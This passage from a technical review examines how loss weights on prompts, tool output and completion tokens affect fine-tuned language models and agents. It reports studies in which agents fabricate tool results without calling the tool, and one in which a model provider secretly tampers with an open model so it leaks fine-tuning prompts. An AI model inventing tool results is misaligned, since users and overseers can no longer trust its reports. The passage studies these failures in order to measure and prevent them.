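| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reported loss is the same for both batches at a PLW of 0 or 1, but differs by a factor of 3.5 at the smallest positive PLW, even though the model predicts every token equally well. Real batches differ less than these two, but the experiment shows the same pattern. The paper does not specify its normaliser, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, the jump should be much smaller on AlpacaDataCleaned, where prompts make up little of each batch.

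Stability can also mean that repeated runs give similar models. Huerta-Enochian and Ko used a single random seed, so their experiment does not test that version of OpenAI's claim.

### Distance from the pretrained parameters

Huerta-Enochian and Ko next measured how far training had moved the parameters. On AlpacaDataShort, models trained with PLWs from 0.0005 to about 0.1 stayed closest to the pretrained model. Complete masking and larger PLWs moved the parameters much farther. On most of the multiple-choice tests, models scored best with PLWs between 0.01 and 0.1, so the researchers propose that a small prompt weight helps by preserving what the model learned in pretraining.

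The ranges match well, but the low end is puzzling because at a PLW of 0.0005 the prompt has only 0.6% of the token weight, which seems too little to keep the parameters from moving far. The prompt's share of the gradient may be larger late in training, once the model predicts the short completions almost perfectly and their gradients have shrunk. Alternatively, the normaliser may again be responsible. Dividing by the number of tokens with nonzero weight would have made the completion's term about 13 times smaller at a PLW of 0.0005 than at 0, and Adam may not have fully cancelled the reduction. Repeating the runs with the weighted count as the normaliser would separate the two explanations, because the completion's term would then be nearly the same at both PLWs.

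### Memorised answers

A model can also do badly on new requests because it has memorized its training answers. To test for this, Huerta-Enochian and Ko had their models answer 10,000 prompts from AlpacaDataShort and compared the output with the training answers. They used BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 100 by counting the sequences of one to four words they share.

The score stayed near 80 for PLWs from 0 to about 0.1 and then fell. Reduced memorisation therefore cannot explain the gains on multiple-choice tests at PLWs below 0.1, but it might explain why the long-answer scores kept rising up to a PLW of 1. Huerta-Enochian and Ko propose that a small PLW preserves the pretrained parameters, that a large one reduces overfitting, and that the benchmark determines which effect helps.

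Answers to AlpacaEval questions also tended to get longer as the prompt loss weight rose. The researchers argue that length alone does not explain the higher win rates, because length rose less steadily than the win rate. Their judge model also had a weaker preference for long answers than AlpacaEval's default judge (0.63 against 0.75).

A lower BLEU score can also mean a model has learned less of the task. At a PLW of 1, completions have only 7.5% of the token weight on AlpacaDataShort, so the model may have trained too little on them. Most of these completions are instructions that the model reconstructs from an answer, and it would reproduce some of their wording even for unseen examples. Measuring BLEU the same way on held-out examples would show how much of the score of 80 comes from memorisation.

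Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on LIMA, then computed the loss on completions only, both for the training data and for a tenth of Tülu V2, which was new to the model.

| Training loss function | Mean loss on LIMA (training data) | Mean loss on Tülu V2 (new data) |
|---|---|---|
| Completion-only | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| Loss on the instruction too | 1.45 | 1.17 |

The two datasets differ in difficulty, so only comparisons within a column are informative. Including the instruction in the loss made the model fit the training answers less closely but predict new answers better. A 0.15-nat fall in loss means the typical probability of a correct token was about 16% higher. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern after training on Alpagasus Dolly 3k and Less MMLU Chat.

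This is good evidence of reduced overfitting, though a completion-only run that stopped earlier might produce a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues also varied the number of passes over the data, and models trained with loss on the instruction generally kept more of their ability on standard tasks, so the advantage does not depend on a particular training length. However, a lower loss on new answers did not always lead to better chat. The LIMA model's AlpacaEval 1.0 win rate was almost the same with and without loss on the instruction.

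They also measured BLEU against the training answers.

| Dataset | Mean completion tokens | BLEU, completion-only | BLEU, loss on the instruction too | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 8 | 72.4 | 69.2 | −3.2 |
| Less Tydiqa | 25 | 69.2 | 65.6 | −3.6 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 31 | 72.3 | 70.5 | −1.8 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 57 | 61.8 | 60.6 | −1.2 |
| Less BBH ICL | 61 | 61.0 | 53.9 | −7.0 |
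| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 68 | 61.0 | 59.0 | −2.0 |
| LIMA | 443 | 18.2 | 17.3 | −0.9 |

The overlap, measured by BLEU, fell on every dataset, and most on the three Less datasets, whose prompts are long relative to their completions. This fits the idea that prompt loss reduces overfitting most where completions provide little training. However, the fall in overlap does not fully explain the benchmark results. Alpagasus Dolly 9k had the largest gain in AlpacaEval win rate but nearly the smallest fall in BLEU. Across the seven datasets, the rank correlation between the fall in BLEU and the gain in win rate is only 0.39, but 0.89 without Dolly 9k.

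### The probability of prompts

Chatterjee and colleagues computed the average log-probability per token of prompts and completions in training examples from Tülu-v2, before and after tuning. Completion-only training made the prompts less probable. For the Llama and Gemma models, it left the probabilities of the completions largely unchanged.

The drop occurs because the model uses the same parameters to predict prompt and completion tokens. When training changes those parameters to suit the completions, the predictions of prompt tokens change too, and completion-only loss does not correct them because it leaves them out.

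Compared with completion-only training, training with the best pair of weights for each model made the Llama and Gemma models give prompts much higher probabilities, close to those of the completions. The completions became no more probable, and in some cases less. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that this balance helps the models understand instructions and reduces overfitting to common answer patterns.

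The measurements support the first half of this suggestion only indirectly. The prompts came from the training data, so loss on them was bound to make them more probable. Held-out prompts would be a better test. Mistral-7B is also a counterexample on Tülu-v2, because completion-only training lowered its prompt probabilities too, but its IFEval score did not collapse, and its best pair of loss weights had a prompt weight of zero. Predicting a request and acting on it are different abilities, so a model can follow an instruction to write three lines about rain even if it gave that instruction a low probability.

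Preserving the model's ability to predict text could matter more directly on multiple-choice tests such as PIQA and WinoGrande, which are scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the given options. A model whose predictions have drifted away from ordinary text may rank those options worse. This would help explain why Shi and colleagues found some of their largest gains in commonsense reasoning, where completion-only training had lowered scores most. No one has tested the link by measuring both the drift and the scores across many models.

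### Comparison with other regularisers

If prompt loss works by restraining training, a more common restraint might do the same without training the model to write prompts. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tried four on AlpacaDataShort:

- Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero.
- A distance penalty pulls them towards their pretrained values.
- Dropout randomly disables some of the model's attention connections during training.
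- Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the others.

They used each method with the prompt masked and with full-sequence loss, and report the best result for each. They calculate the scaled score as in their main experiment and the plain average from the original scores. Both leave out the translation tests.

| Method | LLaMA 1, scaled | LLaMA 1, plain | LLaMA 2, scaled | LLaMA 2, plain |
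|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.795 | 0.507 | 0.773 | 0.537 |
| Distance penalty | 0.812 | 0.505 | 0.772 | 0.538 |
| Dropout | 0.783 | 0.500 | 0.805 | 0.541 |
| Label smoothing | 0.785 | 0.500 | 0.837 | 0.538 |
| Fractional PLW | 0.855 | 0.506 | 0.894 | 0.537 |

A fractional PLW has the highest scaled score for both models, and Huerta-Enochian and Ko conclude that other regularisers cannot easily replace it. However, the unscaled averages barely differ, and scaling can enlarge differences that are only noise. The fractional PLW score is also the best result from eight PLW values.

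The advantage of fractional PLWs came from the multiple-choice tests and the written form of TruthfulQA. They did slightly worse than several alternatives on AlpacaEval, PandaLM and the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. On this evidence, a developer who wants a model that writes long answers has little reason to prefer a fractional PLW to an ordinary regulariser.

The distance penalty's lower scaled scores suggest that a small PLW does more than keep the parameters near their pretrained values. If that were its only benefit, penalising the distance directly should have worked about as well, unless the penalty was too strong or too weak. Three of the four regularisers also worked better with full-sequence loss than with masking, so prompt loss seems to add something that they do not provide.

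Huerta-Enochian and Ko did not test a penalty on changes in the model's predictions, because of its computing and memory cost. Shi and colleagues did. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and they added it to the loss at each token:

$$L = \sum_t \Big[-\ln \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pre}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

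Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the mean score on standard tasks, followed by the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate.

| Training of Llama-2 7B | LIMA | Alpagasus Dolly 9k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.32 / 0.01 | 49.32 / 0.01 |
| Completion-only | 48.79 / 2.58 | 45.54 / 2.28 |
| With KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 48.81 / 2.58 | – |
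| With KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 48.77 / 2.44 | – |
| With KL penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 49.26 / 0.06 | 49.31 / 0.04 |
| Loss on the instruction, no penalty | 49.60 / 2.47 | 48.00 / 2.67 |

At full strength, the KL penalty preserved scores on standard tasks by blocking most of the effect of training, and AlpacaEval scores were almost as low as the untuned model's. Loss on the instruction recovered about two thirds of the lost standard score on Dolly 9k and slightly improved the win rate. A plausible reason for the difference is that a KL penalty on completion tokens directly penalizes changes in how the model answers, while prompt loss adds a second task without penalizing those changes.

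The comparison does not rule out a useful KL penalty. The two weaker settings did little harm to chat performance, but Shi and colleagues report them only for LIMA, where completion-only training had lowered scores on standard tasks by just half a point. For Dolly 9k, where scores had fallen much further, they report only $\lambda = 1$. An intermediate strength, such as 0.3, might have preserved more of both chat and standard-task performance.

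### Completion length and the best prompt weight

The three studies' findings on length seem to conflict. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that the prompt loss weight had a significant effect only on data with short completions, and Shi and colleagues found that loss on the instruction helps most when prompts are long and completions short. But Chatterjee and colleagues report that the best prompt weight rises with the generation ratio, the length of completions relative to prompts.

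These findings are compatible because the first two studies measure how much prompt loss improves the scores, while the third examines which weight gives the best score. A dataset with short completions can benefit greatly from prompt loss and still need only a small weight on each prompt token, because it has so many prompt tokens.

The next table compares the three datasets that Chatterjee and colleagues used. The best weights are their averages over five models and five benchmarks. The generation ratios come from the lengths in the other two studies, so the last two columns are rough estimates.

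| | Tülu-v2 | Cleaned Alpaca | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation ratio | 1.74 | 7.83 | 10.61 |
| Best prompt weight | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Best completion weight | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| PLW from these averages | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Prompt share at that PLW | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| PLW for a 10% prompt share | 0.19 | 0.87 | 1.18 |

Tülu-v2 has the longest prompts relative to its completions and the lowest best prompt loss weight (PLW), but at that PLW its prompts make up the largest share of the loss. A higher best PLW doesn't mean that prompt loss helps more, because if a 10% prompt share were best for every dataset, the best PLW would be six times as high for LIMA as for Tülu-v2 even if prompt loss were equally useful for both.

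The trend has very little support. Chatterjee and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.50 between the generation ratio and the best prompt weight, based on three datasets. The two rankings differ only in the order of Alpaca and LIMA, which are neighbours in both and whose best weights differ by only 0.01. Three of the six possible orderings give a correlation of at least 0.50, so a correlation this high would occur by chance half the time.

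Other properties of the prompts explain the order equally well. Average prompt length, variety of wording and grammatical complexity each correlate at −0.50 with the best weight. The number of training passes also differed, with one over Tülu-v2, two over Alpaca and five over LIMA. More passes give a model more chance to overfit, which could itself raise the best prompt weight.

Chatterjee and colleagues found a stronger correlation, −0.70, between the best prompt weight and the length of the prompts in a benchmark. The average best weight ranged from 0.17 for BBH to 0.48 for IFEval. With only five benchmarks, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 23% of the time. A developer can use prompt share to choose a range of PLWs to test, but these correlations are too weak for choosing a single value.

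### Memorised prompts

Prompt loss trains the model to reproduce prompts, which may contain customers' questions, medical records or other private text. It can therefore make the model memorise more prompts, even when it reduces how many answers the model memorises.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recovery rates. It studies the case where a company fine-tunes an open model on private data, and the model's provider has secretly tampered with the model first. By querying the fine-tuned model, the provider could recover up to 76.3% of 5,000 training prompts word for word, or 94.9% under more favourable conditions. In one comparison on Dolly, the rate was 39.6% for a tampered 7-billion-parameter model and 9.1% for an untampered one.

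Zhang and colleagues attribute the leakage risk to training with loss on the prompts, which they describe as a default in several open training frameworks, including version 0.15.1 of Hugging Face's TRL. Their main experiments do not compare this setting with prompt masking, so they cannot show how much leakage masking would prevent. Some short, common requests may also be easy to guess without memorisation.

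In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) trained two models on about 5,000 examples from each of two collections, one of mathematics problems and one of mathematics and coding problems. They then counted how many training questions the models reproduced almost word for word.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Completion-only loss | Full-sequence loss |
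|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.19% | 1.84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 0.93% | 2.31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 0.61% | 1.19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 0.61% | 1.90% |

Fine-tuning with full-sequence loss increased the rate in all four cases, and masking the prompts prevented 49% to 71% of the increase. The difference was larger when a malicious contributor had added examples intended to increase leakage. With these examples added, the rate for Llama on AceReason was 6.07% with full-sequence loss and 0.77% with masking.

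Masking did not bring the rate back to its level before training. Answers to mathematics problems contain information about the questions, and a model that has learned what kind of questions the data contain may generate close matches to some of them by chance. The percentages also depend on how many times the researchers queried each model, so they are not upper limits on what someone could recover.

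*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why masking the prompt matters. The researchers used completion-only loss and inserted artificial records containing random codes into the training data. The completion always included the code, but in some runs they removed it from the prompt. After training, they hid the code and tested whether the model could recall it from the rest of the record.

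The measure of recall was exposure, which is $\log_2(n/r)$ when the model ranks the correct code in position $r$ among $n$ possible codes. For a four-digit code, exposure is 13.29 if the correct code ranks first and 1 if it ranks in the middle, which is its average position in a random ranking.

The median exposure for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 repetitions when the code was missing from the prompt, but was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions when the prompt included it. In the second case, the model had learned to copy the code from the prompt, and when the researchers put in a different code, it always copied that one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, gave a similar result with longer codes. If the prompt contained the code in a disguised form that the model had to decode, memorisation was generally in between.

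Schwarzschild and colleagues did not train on prompt tokens, but their results suggest that doing so would lead a model to memorise codes that appear in the prompt. Under completion-only loss, the model can copy a code from the prompt, so memorising it does little to lower the loss. If the loss also covers the prompt, the model must predict the code where it first appears, with nothing earlier to copy from. To lower the loss there, it must associate the code with the surrounding text, as their models did when the code was missing from the prompt.

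How much a model leaks will vary with the data and the training schedule. At a constant learning rate, eight repetitions gave GPT-OSS-20B a median exposure of 3.68 when they came early in training and 13.29 when they came late. When the learning rate declined over the run, late repetitions had the least effect.

Evidence on real personal data is less uniform. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied names that appeared in the inputs but not in the target answers. The researchers gave each model a name's first letter and the text before it, then counted how many names it completed correctly. On German hospital discharge summaries, fine-tuning a small Llama model raised the count from 25 to an average of 46 over five runs, although the number of distinct names barely changed. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama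 model, the count fell from 83 to 48. The study did not compare loss masks, so these results cannot show how much prompt loss contributed.

Masking prompts is the safer default when they contain private text. A developer who still wants prompt loss can remove the private text or mask only those tokens, and should test whether the trained model can reproduce that text.

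## Loss on tool output in agent training

An agent works on a task by writing a command or tool call, reading the result, and deciding what to do next. The record of a run therefore alternates between the model's actions and observation tokens from a terminal or another tool. Zhang and colleagues, who made the gradient measurements on agents described earlier, give an example run in which the agent must start a virtual machine so that a user can log in. The table shows a simplified excerpt.

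| Segment | Author | Content | Usual loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | user | Start the machine and leave it running, ready for a login | 0 |
| Action | model | Reasoning, then a command that launches the machine with 1,024 MB of memory | 1 |
| Observation | terminal | A copy of the command and a process number | 0 |
| Action | model | Reasoning, then a command that checks the connection | 1 |
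| Observation | terminal | A line confirming that the port is listening | 0 |

Anyone who trains on such records must again decide how much weight to give the loss on text that the model did not write. Unlike ordinary prompts, each observation depends on the action before it, so learning to predict observations might teach the model what its commands do.

### Why developers mask observations

*Davinci-Tool* (2026) trains on 30,395 demonstrations of tool use and follows the usual rule of computing loss only on the assistant's tokens, with tool outputs as context.

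Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the common reason for not training on tool output. A model trained to predict tool results may learn to write a plausible result instead of calling the tool. A web agent might invent the contents of a page or a confirmation screen, even though its training loss fell smoothly. Verma offers no experiment to support this.

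*RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to query databases, gives two other reasons for masking tool output. First, the output contains database rows, which the model might memorise, just as prompt loss can make it memorise private prompts. Second, reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of a run's tokens according to how well the run went, so including tool output would reward or penalise the model for text it did not produce. The second reason does not apply to an ordinary next-token loss on observations, which the studies below use.

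Masks can also fail without warning. Verma reports that the chat template of the Qwen3.5 models lacks the markers that TRL's `assistant_only_loss` needs to find the assistant's text. Training then either stops with an error or continues with every token masked. Verma recommends checking before training that the mask is as long as the token sequence, keeps at least one token in the loss, and excludes every tool result.

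### Observation loss during supervised fine-tuning

ActObs, a method from Zhang and colleagues, gives observation tokens the same weight as action tokens during SFT and keeps the task prompt masked. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 terminal sessions. For comparison, they also trained a model of each size on the same sessions with loss on actions only.

Both models then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), without any observation loss. Here each group has 16 attempts at one task, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The weight on an attempt's action tokens is its advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

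$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes no gradient.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 16 attempts at each. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a task. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimate for one task is

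$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A task solved in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5%, a pass@8 of 76.7% and a pass@16 of 100%. A model therefore has to solve tasks reliably to get a high pass@1, but can get a high pass@16 by solving many different tasks only occasionally.

| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, actions only | 4.5 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 24.7 |
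| SFT, ActObs | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.9 | 22.5 |
| SFT on actions only, then GRPO | 5.6 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| ActObs, then GRPO | 7.2 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

After SFT, the two 4B models are about equal, and the 8B model with observation loss (ActObs) is slightly behind. After GRPO, ActObs is ahead at 4B. At 8B, it is less reliable on a single attempt but solves more tasks over 16 attempts.

The 8B gain at pass@16 comes from very few tasks. ActObs solved 24 and the comparison model 21. ActObs alone solved five tasks, and the comparison model alone solved two, a split that could easily arise by chance between equally good agents. The 4B gain at pass@1 is firmer, at nearly three standard errors. The strongest result is on a different benchmark, aider-polyglot, which has 225 code-editing tasks. The 4B model's pass@1 there after GRPO was 13.9% with ActObs and 9.7% without it, although ActObs had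 been slightly behind before GRPO. The standard errors cover only the variation between attempts, not how much another training run would change the scores.

The timing of the observation loss also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on observations alone for one pass and then on actions alone for a second. After GRPO, pass@16 was 16.9% for the 4B model and 23.6% for the 8B model, no better than without any observation loss. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from a separate prediction stage, using a 1.5B model and no reinforcement learning. Across four text environments, the success rate was 59.6% when the model learned to predict the next observation before learning from demonstrations, and 61.1% when it skipped that stage. The prediction stage helped in a science simulation but hurt in online shopping and household tasks.

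### Varying the observation weight

Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight on observation tokens for the 8B model. The second column estimates the observations' share of the total weight, assuming all other tokens are actions.

| Observation weight | Observation share | SFT, pass@1 | After GRPO, pass@1 | After GRPO, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.2 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 9.0 | 11.4 | 21.3 |
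| 0.25 | 17% | 9.3 | 11.0 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 7.9 | – | – |
| 1 | 45% | 7.9 | 11.0 | 23.6 |
| 2 | 62% | 8.1 | – | – |

After GRPO, pass@8 rises with every increase in the weight, while pass@1 falls and then levels off. Neighbouring scores differ by about one standard error or less, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single step. If the trend is real, unmasking observations might be worthwhile for an 8B agent, but only if the developer can run several attempts at each task and check the results. The 4B model's pass@1 improved too, so this trade-off may not hold at other sizes.

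### Gradients, variety and mismatched observations

The gradient analysis may explain why the two models respond differently to GRPO. The action and observation gradients become nearly perpendicular early in SFT, so training on actions soon stops helping the model predict observations. By the end of SFT, the action-only model predicts held-out terminal output worse than the pretrained model does, much as completion-only training makes prompts less probable. The ActObs model predicts this output better than the pretrained model does, including error lines and other text that varies, not just the fixed heading that opens every observation.

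Observation loss therefore teaches something that action loss does not, but this does not establish that the extra knowledge causes the gains after GRPO. Near-perpendicular gradients are also unremarkable in themselves, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

The variety of the agent's commands is more directly linked to its scores. After GRPO, the 8B ActObs model had higher entropy than the action-only model (0.779 against 0.716), meaning it spread its probability over more possible next tokens. In the virtual-machine task, the successful ActObs agent changed one launch setting at a time until it reached 1,024 MB of memory. The other agents kept the default 128 MB, which was too little for the system to start. Extra randomness alone did not produce this advantage, since raising the action-only model's sampling temperature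 until its entropy matched solved no additional tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the observations have to correspond to the actions. In the first, they paired actions with observations from other sessions. In the second, they replaced the observations with unrelated production logs of matching length and format.

| 8B model after SFT | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 9.2 | 18.2 |
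| ActObs | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| Observations from other sessions | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Unrelated logs | 7.9 | 16.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that correct pairing matters. But a misplaced observation is also misleading context for the next action, so the first control may have taught the model to ignore feedback. That model repeated the same command after 76% of errors, compared with 52% for ActObs, which fits this explanation. The model trained on unrelated logs scored as well as ActObs. The paper reports both controls only after SFT, before the benefit of ActObs appears. Training the unrelated-logs model further with GRPO would better test whether that benefit depends on true observations.

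A related experiment makes this test look worthwhile. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the next observation, rewarding predictions for similarity to a target. They compared true targets with two controls: observations taken from other moments, and rewards decided by a coin flip. These are the results on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, when the prompt listed the permitted actions.

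| Reward | Correct predictions | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

Training on mismatched targets made the model's predictions much worse but kept most of the gain in task success. Part of the gain probably came from learning to write valid actions, since the share of steps without an executed action fell from 63% to 14–20% under all three rewards. Without the list of permitted actions, the model trained on true observations did worse than the other two trained models. Che and colleagues rewarded written predictions and did not unmask observations in SFT, so their results do not directly contradict ActObs. But they show that an agent's improvement after prediction training is weak evidence that prediction itself helped.

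### Observation loss during reinforcement learning

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add observation loss to GRPO itself. Their reason is that most attempts fail. With Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of attempts solved the task, so the reward provided little gradient, although even a failed attempt contains real output from every command. ECHO's loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{Env}}$$

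where $L_{\text{Env}}$ is the summed token loss on terminal output in an attempt, divided by the number of observation tokens. The researchers leave out the warnings that appear after badly formatted commands, because the model memorises them within about 60 steps.

The experiments covered three models, each trained for 500 steps without the extra loss (GRPO) and with it (ECHO). One of them, OpenThinker, is a Qwen3-8B that had already undergone SFT on about 15,000 expert demonstrations. The table gives the GRPO score first, then the ECHO score.

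| Starting model | 100 held-out tasks, pass@1 | Terminal-Bench 2.0, pass@1 | Terminal-Bench 2.0, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 → 63.7 | 2.70 → 5.17 | 8.99 → 13.48 |
| OpenThinker | 63.5 → 73.1 | 7.64 → 7.87 | 17.98 → 17.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 → 65.0 | 5.17 → 10.79 | 13.48 → 19.10 |

The score nearly doubled, from 2.70% to 5.17%, but that is a rise from 12 to 23 successes in 445 attempts. Shrivastava and colleagues put the standard error of each score at about 1.5 points, so this result is uncertain on its own. The 14B model's gain is clearer, and all three models improved on the held-out tasks, which resemble the training tasks.

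On Terminal-Bench, the gain almost disappears for the model that had already learned from demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar at 8B, where replacing GRPO with ECHO after action-only SFT lowered pass@1 from 12.3% to 9.6% and raised pass@16 from 23.6% to 25.8%. Observation loss during reinforcement learning may therefore provide some of the familiarity with terminals that models otherwise get from demonstrations. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that it recovers about half the benefit of demonstrations on Terminal-Bench.

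The researchers also removed the reward and trained an ECHO model for up to 100 more steps on observation loss alone. Success rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and 5.2 points on another set of terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third. These are the best changes during training. On all three sets, the researchers first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls. They suspect that the method works when the output points directly to the next action, as a Python error message does.

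### Why weights of 0.05 and 1 are not comparable

Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that the useful range was 0.01 to 0.05. At 0.1, performance stalled or declined. At 0.2, some runs collapsed, and agents issued useless commands whose output was easy to predict. This probably happened because the observation updates overwhelmed the much weaker reward signal. The observation loss does not directly reward such commands, because its gradient treats the text of each attempt as fixed.

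ActObs uses a weight of 1 without this collapse, but its weight is defined differently from ECHO's. In a run with 5,500 action tokens and 4,500 observation tokens, a weight of 1 in ActObs gives every token the same coefficient. In ECHO, each observation token has a coefficient of 0.05/4,500, while each action token has its advantage divided by 5,500. If the advantage is 1, an observation token counts 0.06 times as much as an action token. If the terminal prints twice as much text, the ratio falls to 0.03, whereas in ActObs it stays at 1.

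The action losses also differ. ActObs combines two next-token losses on fixed demonstrations, and both always contribute. GRPO's advantages are positive for some attempts and negative for others, so the gradients from different attempts partly cancel. When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the action term vanishes and the whole gradient comes from the observation loss, however small its weight. A weight that suits one method therefore may not suit the other.

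A fixed weight may not be best throughout training either. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) also adds observation loss during GRPO but weights it less on attempts with higher rewards. The total weight on observations therefore falls as the agent improves.

### Testing for invented tool results

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shrivastava and colleagues measure whether observation loss makes agents invent tool results. Their benchmark scores provide some indirect evidence against widespread invention, because an agent that imagined a command's output without running the command would leave the files unchanged and usually fail the task. But these agents fail about nine attempts in ten, so invention could still be common among the failures.

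The danger also depends on the harness, the program that runs the agent. Generation normally stops at the end of the model's turn, and the harness then executes the command and inserts the real output. Even a model that can predict the output cannot write it unless the harness lets generation continue. The end-of-turn token is part of the action, so both kinds of training teach the model to stop there. Loss on the heading that opens a tool result could be riskier than loss on the result itself, because it teaches the model to continue from its own turn into the tool's.

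Such failures occur in practice. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report about a model that ignored the stop sequence "Observation:" and made up a tool response. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Gurram attributes this largely to a harness that set no stop sequence and accepted an action and a final answer in the same piece of text. The study did not vary the loss mask, so it cannot show whether training on observations contributed.

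A direct test would compare two models that differ only in their observation mask, before and after reinforcement learning. The researcher could remove the stop sequence and count how often each model goes on to write a made-up tool result. A second measurement could follow *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), which asks an agent for an exact value that only a tool can supply and has the tool return something unusable. A judge model that sees the tool's response then decides whether the agent reported the problem or made up a value. In that study, the agent's behavior depended almost entirely on whether the response signalled a failure, so the comparison should include failures with and without an error message.

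Another useful test would have the tool return correct but surprising values. An agent that has learned to predict tool output might rely on its prediction over what it reads, even if it always calls the tool. These tests require no new training methods and could use existing pairs of models from either study.

### Double weight on tool calls

Developers can also weight the parts of an action differently. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that gives tool calls a weight of 2, reasoning and final text a weight of 1, and tool results a weight of 0. Tool calls get double weight because a malformed call is a worse failure than imprecise prose. Even a missing bracket can stop a call from running.

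In a turn with 150 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token call, this raises the call's share of the weight from 25% to 40%. The change is moderate, but Lyngkhoi and colleagues justify it by argument. Their main result, a rise from 60% to 69% in exact answers on a legal search task, does not test the change because it comes from GRPO, which does not use these SFT weights.

The double weight also applies to the whole call. Much of a call is brackets, field names and other fixed syntax. Like template text, these tokens soon produce little gradient, so doubling their weight has little effect. The tool's name and the values passed to it may still be hard to predict.

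## Weighting individual completion tokens

Completion-only loss gives every token of an answer the same weight. Most answers contain a few decisive tokens and many routine ones, so in a long completion the decisive tokens contribute only a small share of the loss. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many rules that multiply each completion token's loss by its own weight $w_t$, while the prompt stays masked. The weight can depend on the token's probability under the model, the model's uncertainty at that position, what the pretrained model would have predicted, or the token's position in the answer. The rules differ on whether tokens with low probability under the model should get more weight or less.

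### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token loss by the probability $p_t$ that the model currently gives the target:

$$\ell^{\text{DFT}}_t = -\,\mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\ln p_t$$

The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Without the stop-gradient, the loss would be $-p\ln p$, which is zero at both $p=0$ and $p=1$ and peaks at $p=0.37$. Training would push the probability of a target token towards zero whenever it was below 0.37.

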